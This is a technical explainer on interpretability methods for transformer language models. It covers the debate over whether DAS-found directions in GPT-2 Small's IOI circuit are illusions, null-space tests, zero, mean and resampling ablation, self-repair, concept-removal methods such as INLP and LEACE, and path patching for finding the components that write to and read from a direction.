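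Interchange accuracy is a weaker safeguard in the experiments on stored facts, where patches very often changed the answer but lost their effect without the ignored part. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so the search only had to find a patch that always produces the second fact's answer. They argue that many directions could do this and that few would work for other facts. Testing on new examples would rule out such directions, but not every misleading one. The IOI direction kept its effect on new names and a new template, and that effect still came mostly from the ignored part.

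The MLP layer's hidden activations contain information about the order of the names, since the values along the ignored part separate the two orders well. Wu and colleagues also conclude from the low accuracy in this layer that its hidden activations carry hardly any of this information, but the accuracy shows only that patching the direction rarely changes the answer.

### A correct direction that fails the test

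The strongest argument in the reply is about the toy network with hidden activation (x, 0, x) and output weights w = (0, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues present the third unit as the correct direction in this network and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the false one.

Wu and colleagues apply the null-space test to the third unit. The network reads the hidden activation only through its dot product with w, so the row space is the line through (0, 2, 1). The third unit splits into

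(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

where the first vector is the ignored part and the second is the read part. The ignored part is twice as long as the read part, although the third unit is the one that carries the signal.

With the same base input of 3 and source input of 7, Δ = (4, 0, 4), and patching the third unit changes the output from 3 to 7. The dot product of Δ with the read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is 0.8. If we leave the read part at its original length, the patch adds 0.8·(0, 0.4, 0.2) to the activation, which raises the output by 0.8 to 3.8. Only 20% of the effect remains, a larger loss than in the IOI experiment. By this standard, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call correct is even more suspect than the one they call an illusion.

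Wu and colleagues argue that a direction the network uses will usually have a part that the next matrix ignores. The activations that real inputs produce cover only part of activation space. In the toy network, they all lie on the line through (1, 0, 1). Nothing in training makes these activations orthogonal to the null space of the next matrix, so requiring a direction to have no ignored part would rule out good explanations.

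### Rescaling the read part

The 20% figure depends on leaving the read part at its original length. Wu and colleagues note in their first footnote that the software used for the original experiments rescales both parts to length 1, and they claim that this would make the loss even larger. But in the toy network, rescaling eliminates the loss.

The rescaled read part is (0, 2, 1)/√5. The value of Δ along it is 4/√5, so the patch adds (4/√5)·(0, 2, 1)/√5 = (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the activation. The output rises by 2·1.6 + 0.8 = 4, from 3 to 7, and the third unit keeps its full effect.

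The footnote's claim probably comes from the reply's formula for the loss, (v_null·Δ)(w·v_row). With the original lengths, the formula gives 3.2, which is the correct difference between outputs of 7 and 3.8. With the rescaled parts, it gives 8, but the actual difference between the two patches is 0. The formula gives the correct difference only when the two parts add up to v, and after rescaling they don't.

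Rescaling lets both the third unit and the false direction pass. The read part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 also lies along (0, 2, 1), since that line is the whole row space. After rescaling, both directions have the same read part, and patching along it gives an output of 7. Any direction with a nonzero read part would pass, because the output depends on a single number and the patch sets that number to its value in the source run.

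Two other versions of the test do distinguish the two directions. One treats only the first unit as ignored. Removing the first unit's component from (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch does nothing. The third unit has no component along the first, so it keeps its full effect. The other version treats only the direction (−1, 1, −2)/√6 as ignored, which the output weights ignore just as completely. In this version, (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps its effect and the third unit loses it.

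| What the researcher removes | Output for the third unit | Output for (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 |
| The whole null space, without rescaling | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| The whole null space, with rescaling | 7 | 7 |
| The first unit only | 7 | 3 |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 only | 3 | 7 |

Without rescaling, the false direction even does better than the third unit, keeping 40% of its effect compared with 20%. In the last two rows, the result depends on which ignored direction the researcher removes. Only the notation makes the original axes special in this network, even though the first unit seems a natural choice because it is one of them.

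Makelov and colleagues accept this, since (1, 1, 0)/√2 looks correct when they rotate the axes. They call the distinction between disconnected, dormant and faithful directions in the toy network "artificial" and say they use it only for exposition.

Wu and colleagues extend the argument with another rotation, whose axes are (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and the third unit. These axes contribute x, −x and x to the output, so the network can be described as computing x − x + x. Patching either positive copy of the input from 3 to 7 changes the output to 7. On this view, (1, 1, 0)/√2 is also a correct answer.

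More patches can distinguish the two descriptions. Patching the second unit in the original axes leaves the output at 3, while patching the second rotated axis gives 3 − 7 + 3 = −1. This shows only that the two axes are different directions, not which set of axes describes the network better. Wu and colleagues expect that complex models will often have several fully correct descriptions of this kind.

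### Dormant or cancelling?

The layer 8 MLP differs from the toy network in two ways. Its matrix W reads 768 dimensions instead of one, so different hidden directions usually have different read parts, and a rescaled read part can fail the test, as the IOI direction did. The null space of W is also fixed by the trained weights, and removing all of it leaves no choice of which ignored direction to remove.

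Even so, the result has two possible explanations. Suppose an MLP layer has two hidden units that both hold x, with output weights 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, and the residual stream carries x past the layer, so the output is x. When x is 3, patching the first unit from 3 to 7 changes the output to 3 + 7 − 3 = 7, as if that unit carried the input.

The first unit, (1, 0), splits into an ignored part (0.5, 0.5) and a read part (0.5, −0.5). The ignored part varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The read part could affect the output, but the two units are always equal, so the value along it is always 0. The first unit therefore fails the null-space test completely, with or without rescaling. All the test's results are consistent with describing the unit either as a mix of a disconnected and a dormant direction or as one of two active units whose contributions cancel.

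Makelov and colleagues discuss this possibility. Replacing the whole MLP activation cannot rule it out, because the cancelling contributions change together and still cancel. They also acknowledge that whole components sometimes oppose each other in real transformers, as the "negative" heads oppose the Name Movers in IOI. They concede that they have no agreed definition of a true mechanistic explanation, and defend their reading as plausible.

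Their main reason is that they could train such a direction even in an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the layer 8 MLP's. To leave the model otherwise intact, they kept the real layer and added to its output only the change the patch caused in the random layer's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the one in the real layer. A layer that has learned nothing can therefore produce the same kind of patch, which depends mainly on the layer's position between the heads that write the signal and those that read it.

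They also doubt that strong features would often cancel almost exactly. If such directions exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components, treating them all as genuine would imply that nearly all of those layers take part in the task. Circuit studies have usually found that only a few components matter, so at least some of these directions must be misleading.

This reasoning still assumes that the boundaries between components are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues defend this by arguing that attention heads and MLP layers seem to have different functions. Attention heads do most of the processing in tasks such as IOI that rearrange text from the prompt, while researchers have mostly linked MLP layers to recalling facts and common word pairs. Explanations that mix the two would probably be more complicated. This general pattern supports treating the components as units,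 but it doesn't show what any particular layer does.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They agree that patches of this kind will often work in MLP layers, but see this as a fact about how networks represent information. They would treat any clear examples found in real models as interesting evidence of "latent causal structure". They also object to drawing conclusions from the plots of values along each part, because activations can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little or no effect on the output.

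That last objection applies to the plots but not to the null-space test as a whole. The test uses the equation W·v_null = 0 to support the claim that the ignored part has no effect, and a patch to support the claim that the read part has little effect on normal inputs. The plots are needed only to show that the ignored part correlates with the order of the names.

The two sides disagree mainly about what to call a patch that makes a layer do something it normally does not do. Their measurements agree closely, and they share an author. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2024, which kept the word "illusion" in its title.

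### What the test can decide

The null-space test can show whether a patch's effect depends on variation that W removes. For the layer 8 direction it mostly does, which is good evidence that the MLP doesn't normally pass the order of the names to the Name Movers along W·v_row. This conclusion holds whether the direction is dormant or part of a cancelling pair, because in both cases the layer's normal output contains little of the signal that the patch adds. It doesn't require calling the patch an illusion. The result is compatible with v having the potential to influence the answer, but it removes the main support for the claim that the model uses v for this purpose.

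The length of the ignored part does not by itself determine whether the effect survives. If v points exactly along Δ, the difference between the two runs, then the rescaled read part has exactly the same effect as v, no matter how much of v lies in the null space. This is because v_row·Δ/|v_row|² and v·Δ both equal the length of Δ. This answers the geometric objection for such directions, but only if the read part is rescaled, so researchers who report the test should state whether they rescaled it.

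Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. The false direction in the toy network passes because the output reads only one number, and the test will often be nearly as undiscriminating when a matrix reads few dimensions. The test also needs a well-defined ignored part, and the residual stream doesn't have one. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignore, so they had to choose which heads to count as readers. When they chose the three main Name Movers, their residual-stream direction kept most of its effect.

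## What does removing the direction show?

Ablation tests whether the model needs the value stored along v, while a patch tests whether it responds to a different value. If GPT-2 Small uses v to carry the order of the names after layer 8, removing the activation's component along v should weaken its answers in IOI without affecting its predictions on unrelated sentences. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) takes a standard for such experiments from earlier research on language. By that standard, a good intervention alters one factor, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and changes behaviour in the way a theory predicts.

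### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

The result of an ablation can depend on which replacement value the researcher picks. Suppose a, the value along v, is 2 when Mary comes first and 6 when John does, and the two orders are equally common. Zero ablation sets a to 0, mean ablation sets it to 4, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on another randomly chosen input, which is either 2 or 6.

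Two components might read this value later in the model. One computes a − 4, whose sign differs between the two orders. The other computes (a − 4)², which is 4 for both orders, so it doesn't use the feature.

| Value along v | Output of a − 4 | Output of (a − 4)² |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (2 or 6) | −2 or 2, depending on the order | 4 |
| Zero | −4 | 16 |
| Mean (4) | 0 | 0 |
| From a random other input (2 or 6) | −2 or 2, regardless of the order | 4 |

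After any of the three ablations, a − 4 no longer depends on the order of the names. But in a component that computes (a − 4)², zero ablation quadruples the output and mean ablation reduces it to zero, even though the output never depended on the order. Only resampling leaves the output unchanged, which correctly shows that the component does not use the feature.

Mean and resampling ablation can also disagree about a feature that the model does use. Wang and colleagues fitted the logit difference in IOI as 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is the position signal and t is the token signal. Resampling makes p correct in half the sentences and inverts it in the rest, so the logit difference is either 3.30 or −1.32, and the model gets about half the sentences wrong. If mean ablation sets p to 0 and the formula still holds, the logit difference is 0.99 in every sentence, and the model usually gives the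 right name. The average logit difference is 0.99 under both ablations, but the accuracy is very different.

Zero ablation can have a further side effect through the normalisation step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that removing an attention head's output usually shortens the stream. S then falls to a smaller value S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. The score of the correct next token changes by

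(S/S′ − 1)·(original score) + (S/S′)·(change in the head's direct contribution)

For example, if the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, then removing the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale adds 0.30, which offsets more than half of the 0.51 loss.

Rushing and Nanda measured this effect for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. S was larger than S′ on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though that head had contributed positively to it.

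### Controls

Removing anything from an activation may do some damage, so researchers usually remove an equal number of random directions as a control. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, used this control and a stricter one. They trained small transformers to do arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. For each language, they found the eight directions in the 128-dimensional residual stream along which the average activations for different answers varied most. They then replaced the values along these directions with their mean.

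In models that had learned only addition, removing a language's own subspace just before the output lowered accuracy by 99.2 percentage points. Removing the subspace estimated from the other language lowered it by 98.9 points, and removing a random subspace lowered it by 0.1. As a stricter control, Riemenschneider and Frank removed the corresponding subspace of a separately trained model, which also lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The damage was thus specific to the directions the model used for its answers. But this control added little to the random one here, because separately trained models represent their answers along different directions. Their subspaces overlapped by 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces.

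Removing a random subspace can hurt performance too. In models that had also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, it lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, with a standard deviation of 21 points between models. Removing the model's own subspace lowered accuracy far more, by 98 points, but a drop of 20 points would not have been evidence that a subspace mattered in these models.

The experiment also shows that removal can reveal little about individual directions. Both languages depended on nearly the same subspace, but in the addition-only models the two languages' directions for the same number were unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015.

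In a large model, removing random directions can be too weak a control, because each one captures very little of the variation between inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) compared activations for the same maths problems in different languages. In one layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, 100 directions estimated from translations captured 74% of the variation between languages, while 100 random directions captured less than 3%. A fairer control removes directions chosen without any information about the feature, but along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the feature's direction.

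Another control applies the same ablation to inputs where the feature is irrelevant. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for directions that signal grammatical errors. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They selected the directions that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on matching grammatical ones. If these directions signal errors, ablating them should raise the probability the model gives to ungrammatical sentences and barely change the probability it gives to grammatical ones.

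Ablation usually made the ungrammatical sentences more probable, but in most cases it also affected the grammatical ones. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, ablating the selected directions raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23, while ablating random learned directions lowered both by about 0.02. The selected directions seem to affect the probability the model assigns to sentences in general. The experiment would have appeared to succeed if it had compared selected and random directions only on ungrammatical sentences. Across 13 grammatical phenomena and six models, Hardy and Padó found only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, that met all their criteria with statistical significance.

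### Removal just before the output

Where a direction is removed limits what the removal can show. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers to predict which brackets could come next at each position in strings that interleave several kinds of balanced brackets. Singh then trained linear probes to predict how many brackets of each kind were still open, took the main direction of a probe's weights, and set the final hidden states' component along it to zero. With six kinds of bracket, the share of strings that the model got entirely right fell to near 0%, while removing random directions had no effect.

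That measure exaggerates the damage, because one wrong position makes the whole string count as wrong. If errors were independent, a model that is right at 90% of positions would get only about 4% of 30-token strings entirely right.

More importantly, Singh passed the ablated states only to the output head, the last step that turns them into predictions, and did not rerun the rest of the transformer. The experiment therefore shows that the output head uses the direction. It cannot show whether the attention or MLP layer uses the number of open brackets, or whether later layers would have compensated for the loss. Singh takes the sharp collapse as a sign that no other encoding partly makes up for the missing direction, but this can only apply to what the output head uses from the final state.

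The head's task is also almost the same as the probe's, because a closing bracket is allowed exactly when at least one bracket of its kind is open. Deleting the direction that separates these two cases in the final state therefore nearly deletes the answer.

### Amnesic probing and linear concept removal

Earlier experiments on removal often had the same design. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides, uses the grammatical information that probes can find in it. Their removal method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), trains a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then projects the activations onto the null space of the probe's weights, which deletes the directions the probe relied on. It repeats both steps on what remains until a new probe does hardly better than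 always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues then fed the edited final-layer activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Before removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words themselves were visible in the input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
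|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing 264 random directions, which is good evidence that the model uses it. A probe could also detect where phrases start, and did so well, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested with amnesic probing, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal. However, a property that the word-prediction layer doesn't use may still matter in earlier layers.

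The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random ones did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the deleted labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the prediction layer. This more than restored the original accuracy for part of speech, but accuracy for grammatical relations recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had also removed other information.

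The opposite problem arises when a property has few classes and INLP removes only a few directions. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences for which the answer depends on exactly two known features. In the two models that did best on these sentences, removing both features barely changed accuracy, which fell by 1.7 points in one and rose by 0.3 points in the other.

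They then removed the correct answer itself, which lowered the score of one of these models by only 1.6 points. New probes could recover the answer from the cleaned activations only about 41% of the time, but the model's output head still gave it 78% of the time, so the information must still have been there. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the removal worked, and the small effect of removing the two features is not good evidence that the model ignores them.

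Rozanova and colleagues also found that a single random control can be misleading. When they deleted all but a few randomly chosen directions, as few as three sometimes matched the full activation's accuracy, but other random selections did far worse. Researchers therefore need to repeat the random control many times.

Later methods remove a concept in one step. Belrose and colleagues published LEACE in 2023, which finds the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared error, that leaves a linear probe unable to do better than a constant guess. It replaces h by

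h − Σ^(1/2) Q Qᵀ Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where μ is the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, and the columns of Q span the concept's directions in the rescaled space. Afterwards, the average activation is the same for every class. This guarantee holds only for linear probes and for the data from which the researcher estimated the averages.

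### Decoding a feature after its removal

Punglia and colleagues tested whether removing an estimated "language subspace" removes information about language. They used 7,500 competition maths problems in English, with existing machine translations into ten other languages, and computed the average activation for each language in four language models. The differences between these averages span a ten-dimensional subspace, which they projected out of the activations for 250 easier problems in the same eleven languages. They then used two kinds of probe to try to identify the language from the remaining activations.

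A *frozen probe* was trained on the original activations and tested on the edited ones. At the layers chosen for comparison, its accuracy fell from 100% to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, and to 95% in the fourth. A *retrained probe*, trained on the edited activations, identified the language more than 99.7% of the time at every layer. It did equally well after up to 100 dimensions were removed using another method of estimating the subspace. A drop in a frozen probe's accuracy therefore shows only that the old decision rule no longer works.

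Removing ten high-variance directions, chosen without language labels, also lowered the frozen probe's accuracy, to between 19% and 36% in the same three models. Removing ten random directions left it at 100%, so a comparison with random directions alone would have made the probe's drop look specific to language.

Some of the information may survive because the problems changed. Removing all the differences between the averages makes them equal on the competition problems, where a linear probe could then do no better than guess, but the averages can still differ along other directions on the easier problems. This makes the warning more relevant, because researchers usually want to draw conclusions about new inputs. The probes don't show whether the models use the surviving information, because Punglia and colleagues edited each layer separately and did not pass the edited activations on to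 later layers.

### When removal has little effect

An ablation can leave behaviour intact because it removed too little, as in the experiment by Rozanova and colleagues, or because the rest of the model compensates, which researchers call *self-repair*. In IOI, the three main Name Movers copy the correct name into the output, yet Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that deleting them reduced the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

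McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found similar compensation in factual recall, where another attention layer compensated when one was ablated. Rushing and Nanda extended the finding to single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied so much from token to token that researchers cannot correct for it with a fixed factor. Sometimes the score even rose after ablation.

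Self-repair has several causes. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of it to the normalisation step. They also found a few MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes much of the effect in IOI to two groups of heads that respond to the Name Movers' output. Without that output, backup heads attend more to the correct name and raise its score, while "negative" heads, which normally lower its score, attend to it less.

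Ablating one component at a time can fail to reveal a backup. Suppose two heads can each supply the answer, and the later one acts only when the earlier one has not. Ablating either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, and ablating both removes it. In the intact model, the backup looks the same as a head unrelated to the task.

Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate head twice, once with the main Name Movers intact and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. Their method's ROC-AUC, the probability that a known backup ranks above another head, was 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. It fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups responded to the loss of the Name Movers in particular.

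They also removed the Name Movers while holding the known backups at their outputs from the intact model, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This check is also useful for directions because it separates what the model loses from what later components restore. The ranking is less reliable outside this well-studied circuit. In tests on four kinds of attention head, its average rank correlation with measured repair was 0.12.

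Ablating a direction v in the residual stream also takes the feature away from any backup head that reads v, so that head cannot restore the feature from v. But the model may keep a copy of the feature along another direction, or have other information that leads to the same answer. In IOI, for example, the token signal still favours "Mary" after the position signal is gone. So accuracy may stay high after ablation even if the model was using v.

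### When removal does harm for another reason

The direction may carry other information that the behaviour needs, as the attempt to remove grammatical relations from BERT showed. Removing the direction may also produce an abnormal activation that disrupts later layers, regardless of what information the direction carries.

An edit can raise a model's accuracy for the wrong reason. Punglia and colleagues also edited Qwen2.5-7B while it solved maths problems, weakening the language subspace in the middle layers and strengthening it near the output. With one setting, the share of correct answers rose from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the requested language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in the requested language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Simply giving the model worked examples and an answer cue in English or Chinese also raised its accuracy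 and made it switch languages. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the edit improved the reasoning itself by reducing interference from differences between languages.

Removing a direction can also have a large effect even if the model does not normally use it. In a network with hidden activation (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), the third unit carries the input to the output. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, with the second, which is dormant. Setting the value along this mixed direction to zero changes the activation to (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is 2·(−x/2) + x = 0 for every input. Setting the third unit to zero also makes the output 0, so this test does not distinguish the mixed direction from the unit that carries the signal.

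The ablation pushes the dormant unit to −x/2, a value it never normally takes, and this cancels the third unit's contribution. Makelov and colleagues relied on the same mechanism in GPT2-XL when they reproduced weight edits by subtracting (v·h)v from the activation. Mean ablation has the same problem, since in the small network it makes the output equal to the average input whether applied to the mixed direction or to the third unit. Resampling along v also has this problem, because it is a patch from a random source run.

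## Which components write to the direction, and which read from it?

If GPT-2 Small uses a direction v to carry the order of the names, some component must set the value along v and a later one must respond to it. Patching and ablation don't identify these components, because both change the activation at one place and measure only the output. A researcher can find them by looking for the components that write to v, then looking for those that read from it, and finally changing only the connection between the two.

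### Finding the writers

The residual stream is a sum, so the value along v is a sum too. At the last token after layer 8, the stream is

h = c₀ + c₁ + … + c₁₁₇

where c₀ is the token's initial vector and the other terms are the outputs of the 12 heads and one MLP layer in each of the nine layers so far. (We can ignore constant bias terms, which do not depend on the input.) Taking the dot product with v gives

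v·h = v·c₀ + v·c₁ + … + v·c₁₁₇

so each component makes its own contribution to the value along v. A writer of the feature is a component whose contribution changes with the feature. For component i, this change is v·c_i(source) − v·c_i(base), and the changes of all the components add up exactly to the difference that a patch along v would copy.

Suppose the value along v is 2 when Mary comes first and 6 when John does. One head contributes 3 in both cases, and another contributes −1 in the first case and 3 in the second. The first head's contribution is large but doesn't depend on the order, so the second head accounts for the whole difference.

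This calculation covers only direct contributions. If a head in layer 5 supplies the information that a head in layer 8 then writes along v, the layer 5 head may contribute nothing along v itself.

### Finding the readers

A later attention head can read v through its query, key or value matrix. The Name Mover heads use the position signal to decide where to attend from the last token, so the relevant matrix is the query matrix W_Q. Leaving aside the normalisation step, a head's query is W_Q·h, and its attention score for a token is the dot product of this query with that token's key. If k₁ and k₂ are the keys at the first and second name, the difference between the two scores is

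(W_Q·h)·(k₁ − k₂)

Moving h by an amount δ along v changes this difference by

δ(v·g), with g = W_Qᵀ(k₁ − k₂)

The vector g is the gradient of the score difference, the direction in which a small step shifts attention between the two names the most. A head can read v without using it to choose between the names. If W_Q·v is large but orthogonal to k₁ − k₂, changing the value along v changes the query but not the difference between the two names' scores.

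Makelov and colleagues computed this gradient for the three main Name Movers, averaged it over many sentences and the three heads, and scaled the result to length 1. They also tried a formula that needs no differentiation, W_Q⁺(k₁ − k₂), where W_Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_Q. This formula gives the smallest change to h that changes the query by k₁ − k₂. That is not quite the same as the direction with the greatest effect, but the results were broadly similar.

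### Patching only the connection

Finding that one component writes to v and another reads from it doesn't establish how the two are connected. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that an ordinary patch to head A doesn't show whether A influences C directly or only through B, because the patch affects every later component. Path patching separates these cases by letting the change reach only one chosen component.

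Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to find the IOI circuit. To test the path from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9, for example, they would:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI sentence again, giving head 8.6 its output from the sentence with unrelated names. Hold every other head's output at its original value, but recompute the MLP layers and the normalisation steps.
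3. Record the query that head 9.9 would compute from the resulting residual stream.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more with this query in head 9.9 and no other changes, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with the original one.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure as four runs of the model. The paper starts, as Wang and colleagues did, with paths from single heads to the output. In IOI, those first tests identified the three main Name Movers, whose attention to the correct name averaged 0.59. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had large effects of the opposite sign.

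Wang and colleagues then tested paths to the Name Movers' queries and found that the four S-Inhibition heads had the largest effects. Patching all four paths at once made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The heads that detect the repetition at the second "John", one step before the S-Inhibition heads, seem to supply the position signal but not the token signal. Replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences where the position was different lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as the corresponding change to the S-Inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with another repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

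Path patching can also be limited to one direction. If c is the writer's output, the researcher adds only [v·(c_source − c_base)]v to the stream that the reader receives. Leaving aside normalisation and any MLP layers in between, the reader's score difference changes by

[v·(c_source − c_base)]·(v·g)

The first factor measures how much the writer's contribution along v depends on the feature, and the second measures how strongly the reader responds to v. If either is zero, the direction carries no information about the feature between these two components.

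### The name-order direction in the residual stream

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train a direction for the position signal in the residual stream at the last token after layer 8, between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. They compared it with the gradient direction, which they had calculated from the Name Movers' attention without patching. Half of the training pairs used the same names in both sentences, and the other half used four different names, so the trained direction could not rely on particular names.

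The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.78, while two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have one of about 0.04. The two directions are still 39° apart, but one method used the model's answers and the other used its attention scores, so their agreement is good evidence that the patch works through the Name Movers.

To check whether the patches depended on variation that these heads ignore, Makelov and colleagues split each direction into a part that the three heads' query matrices read and a part that they don't. Each matrix reads 64 dimensions, so together they read 192 of the stream's 768. For a random direction of length 1, the part they read would be about 0.5 long. It is 0.91 long for the trained direction and 0.98 for the gradient direction.

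| What the patch replaces | Average reduction in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The entire residual stream at this place | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The value along the trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The value along its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The value along its unread part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| The value along the gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The value along its read part | 106.5% | 40.6% |
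| The value along its unread part | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Removing the unread part of the trained direction reduces the direction's effect by less than a tenth. The corresponding test on the direction in the layer 8 MLP reduced its effect by more than two thirds. The unread part of the trained direction still has a small effect of its own, which is possible because other heads can read it. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the trained direction is more effective than the gradient direction because it can also influence later heads, such as the backup Name Movers.

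In Wang and colleagues' experiments, inverting only the position signal reduced the logit difference by 128%. This gives a rough estimate of how large the effect should be, since the two studies used different sentences, and the effect of the read part is very close to it.

The trained direction itself has a somewhat larger effect than replacing the entire stream, but this is not stronger evidence. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, for small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole activation, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together have the opposite effect on the output.

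A trained subspace with 100 dimensions illustrates the same point. Makelov and colleagues used it to reduce the logit difference by 190%, and by 200% after splitting each basis vector into a part that head 9.9's query matrix reads and a part that it doesn't. The subspace's effect therefore doesn't depend on keeping the two parts together. But the effect is well above what inverting the position signal produces, and it can't come from copying a different token signal, because the two sentences contain the same names. The single direction more closely matches what the S-Inhibition heads write.

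#### Which heads write to it

Makelov and colleagues computed the dot product of the trained direction with the output of every head and MLP layer at the last token. Most of the values were low. Among the heads, only the S-Inhibition heads had values that depended on the order of the names.

This test also distinguishes the trained direction from the misleading one in the layer 8 MLP. Patching the MLP direction affects the answer because it makes the layer write almost exactly along the trained residual-stream direction. Normally, only the S-Inhibition heads write the signal along that direction.

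The direction's position in the network is also consistent with the S-Inhibition heads writing to it and the Name Movers reading from it. When Makelov and colleagues trained a direction at each layer, the effect was largest after layer 8 and remained high in neighbouring layers, where some S-Inhibition heads have already written or some Name Movers have yet to read. Directions trained on the outputs of different subsets of the S-Inhibition heads were also similar, which suggests that the heads share a direction and that the search did not just find one of many equally good solutions.

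The evidence that the S-Inhibition heads send the order to the Name Movers along v is still indirect. Wang and colleagues showed that the path from these heads to the Name Movers' queries matters, but they replaced the heads' complete outputs, using sentences that removed the position and token signals together. Makelov and colleagues studied the direction on its own but did not patch it along that path alone. Patching only v along only that path would test the claim directly.

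#### Behaviour on ordinary text

In IOI sentences, the position signal is most active at words after which a repeated name is likely. To see whether the direction has a similar role elsewhere, Makelov and colleagues selected passages with especially high or low values along it from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For each passage, they recorded where the Name Movers attended and how ablating the direction changed this attention and the next word's probability.

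The results are annotated examples, not a score for the whole sample. Examples at extreme values can suggest what else the direction responds to, but they cannot show how often it carries the order of names in ordinary text, or whether it has another function at the more common moderate values. The evidence that the model uses this direction for name order is therefore much stronger for IOI sentences than for text in general.

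### Why search in the residual stream?

The real signal can bypass a patch inside an MLP layer, but not a patch to the residual stream at the same token. A dormant direction that imitates the feature is also less likely in the residual stream. After layer 8, the S-Inhibition heads have already written along the direction that the Name Movers read, so its value does vary with the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running searches such as DAS at points that all the information must pass through, especially the residual stream.

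This reduces the risk but does not remove it. The stream at one token does not contain all the information in the model, so heads in layers 9 to 11 could still fetch information about the order from the residual stream at the second "John". A trained direction can also mix a part that the Name Movers do not read with a dormant one, since their queries do not read 576 of the 768 dimensions. The researcher therefore still needs to check the unread part and find the components that write to the direction.

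### How many paths are there?

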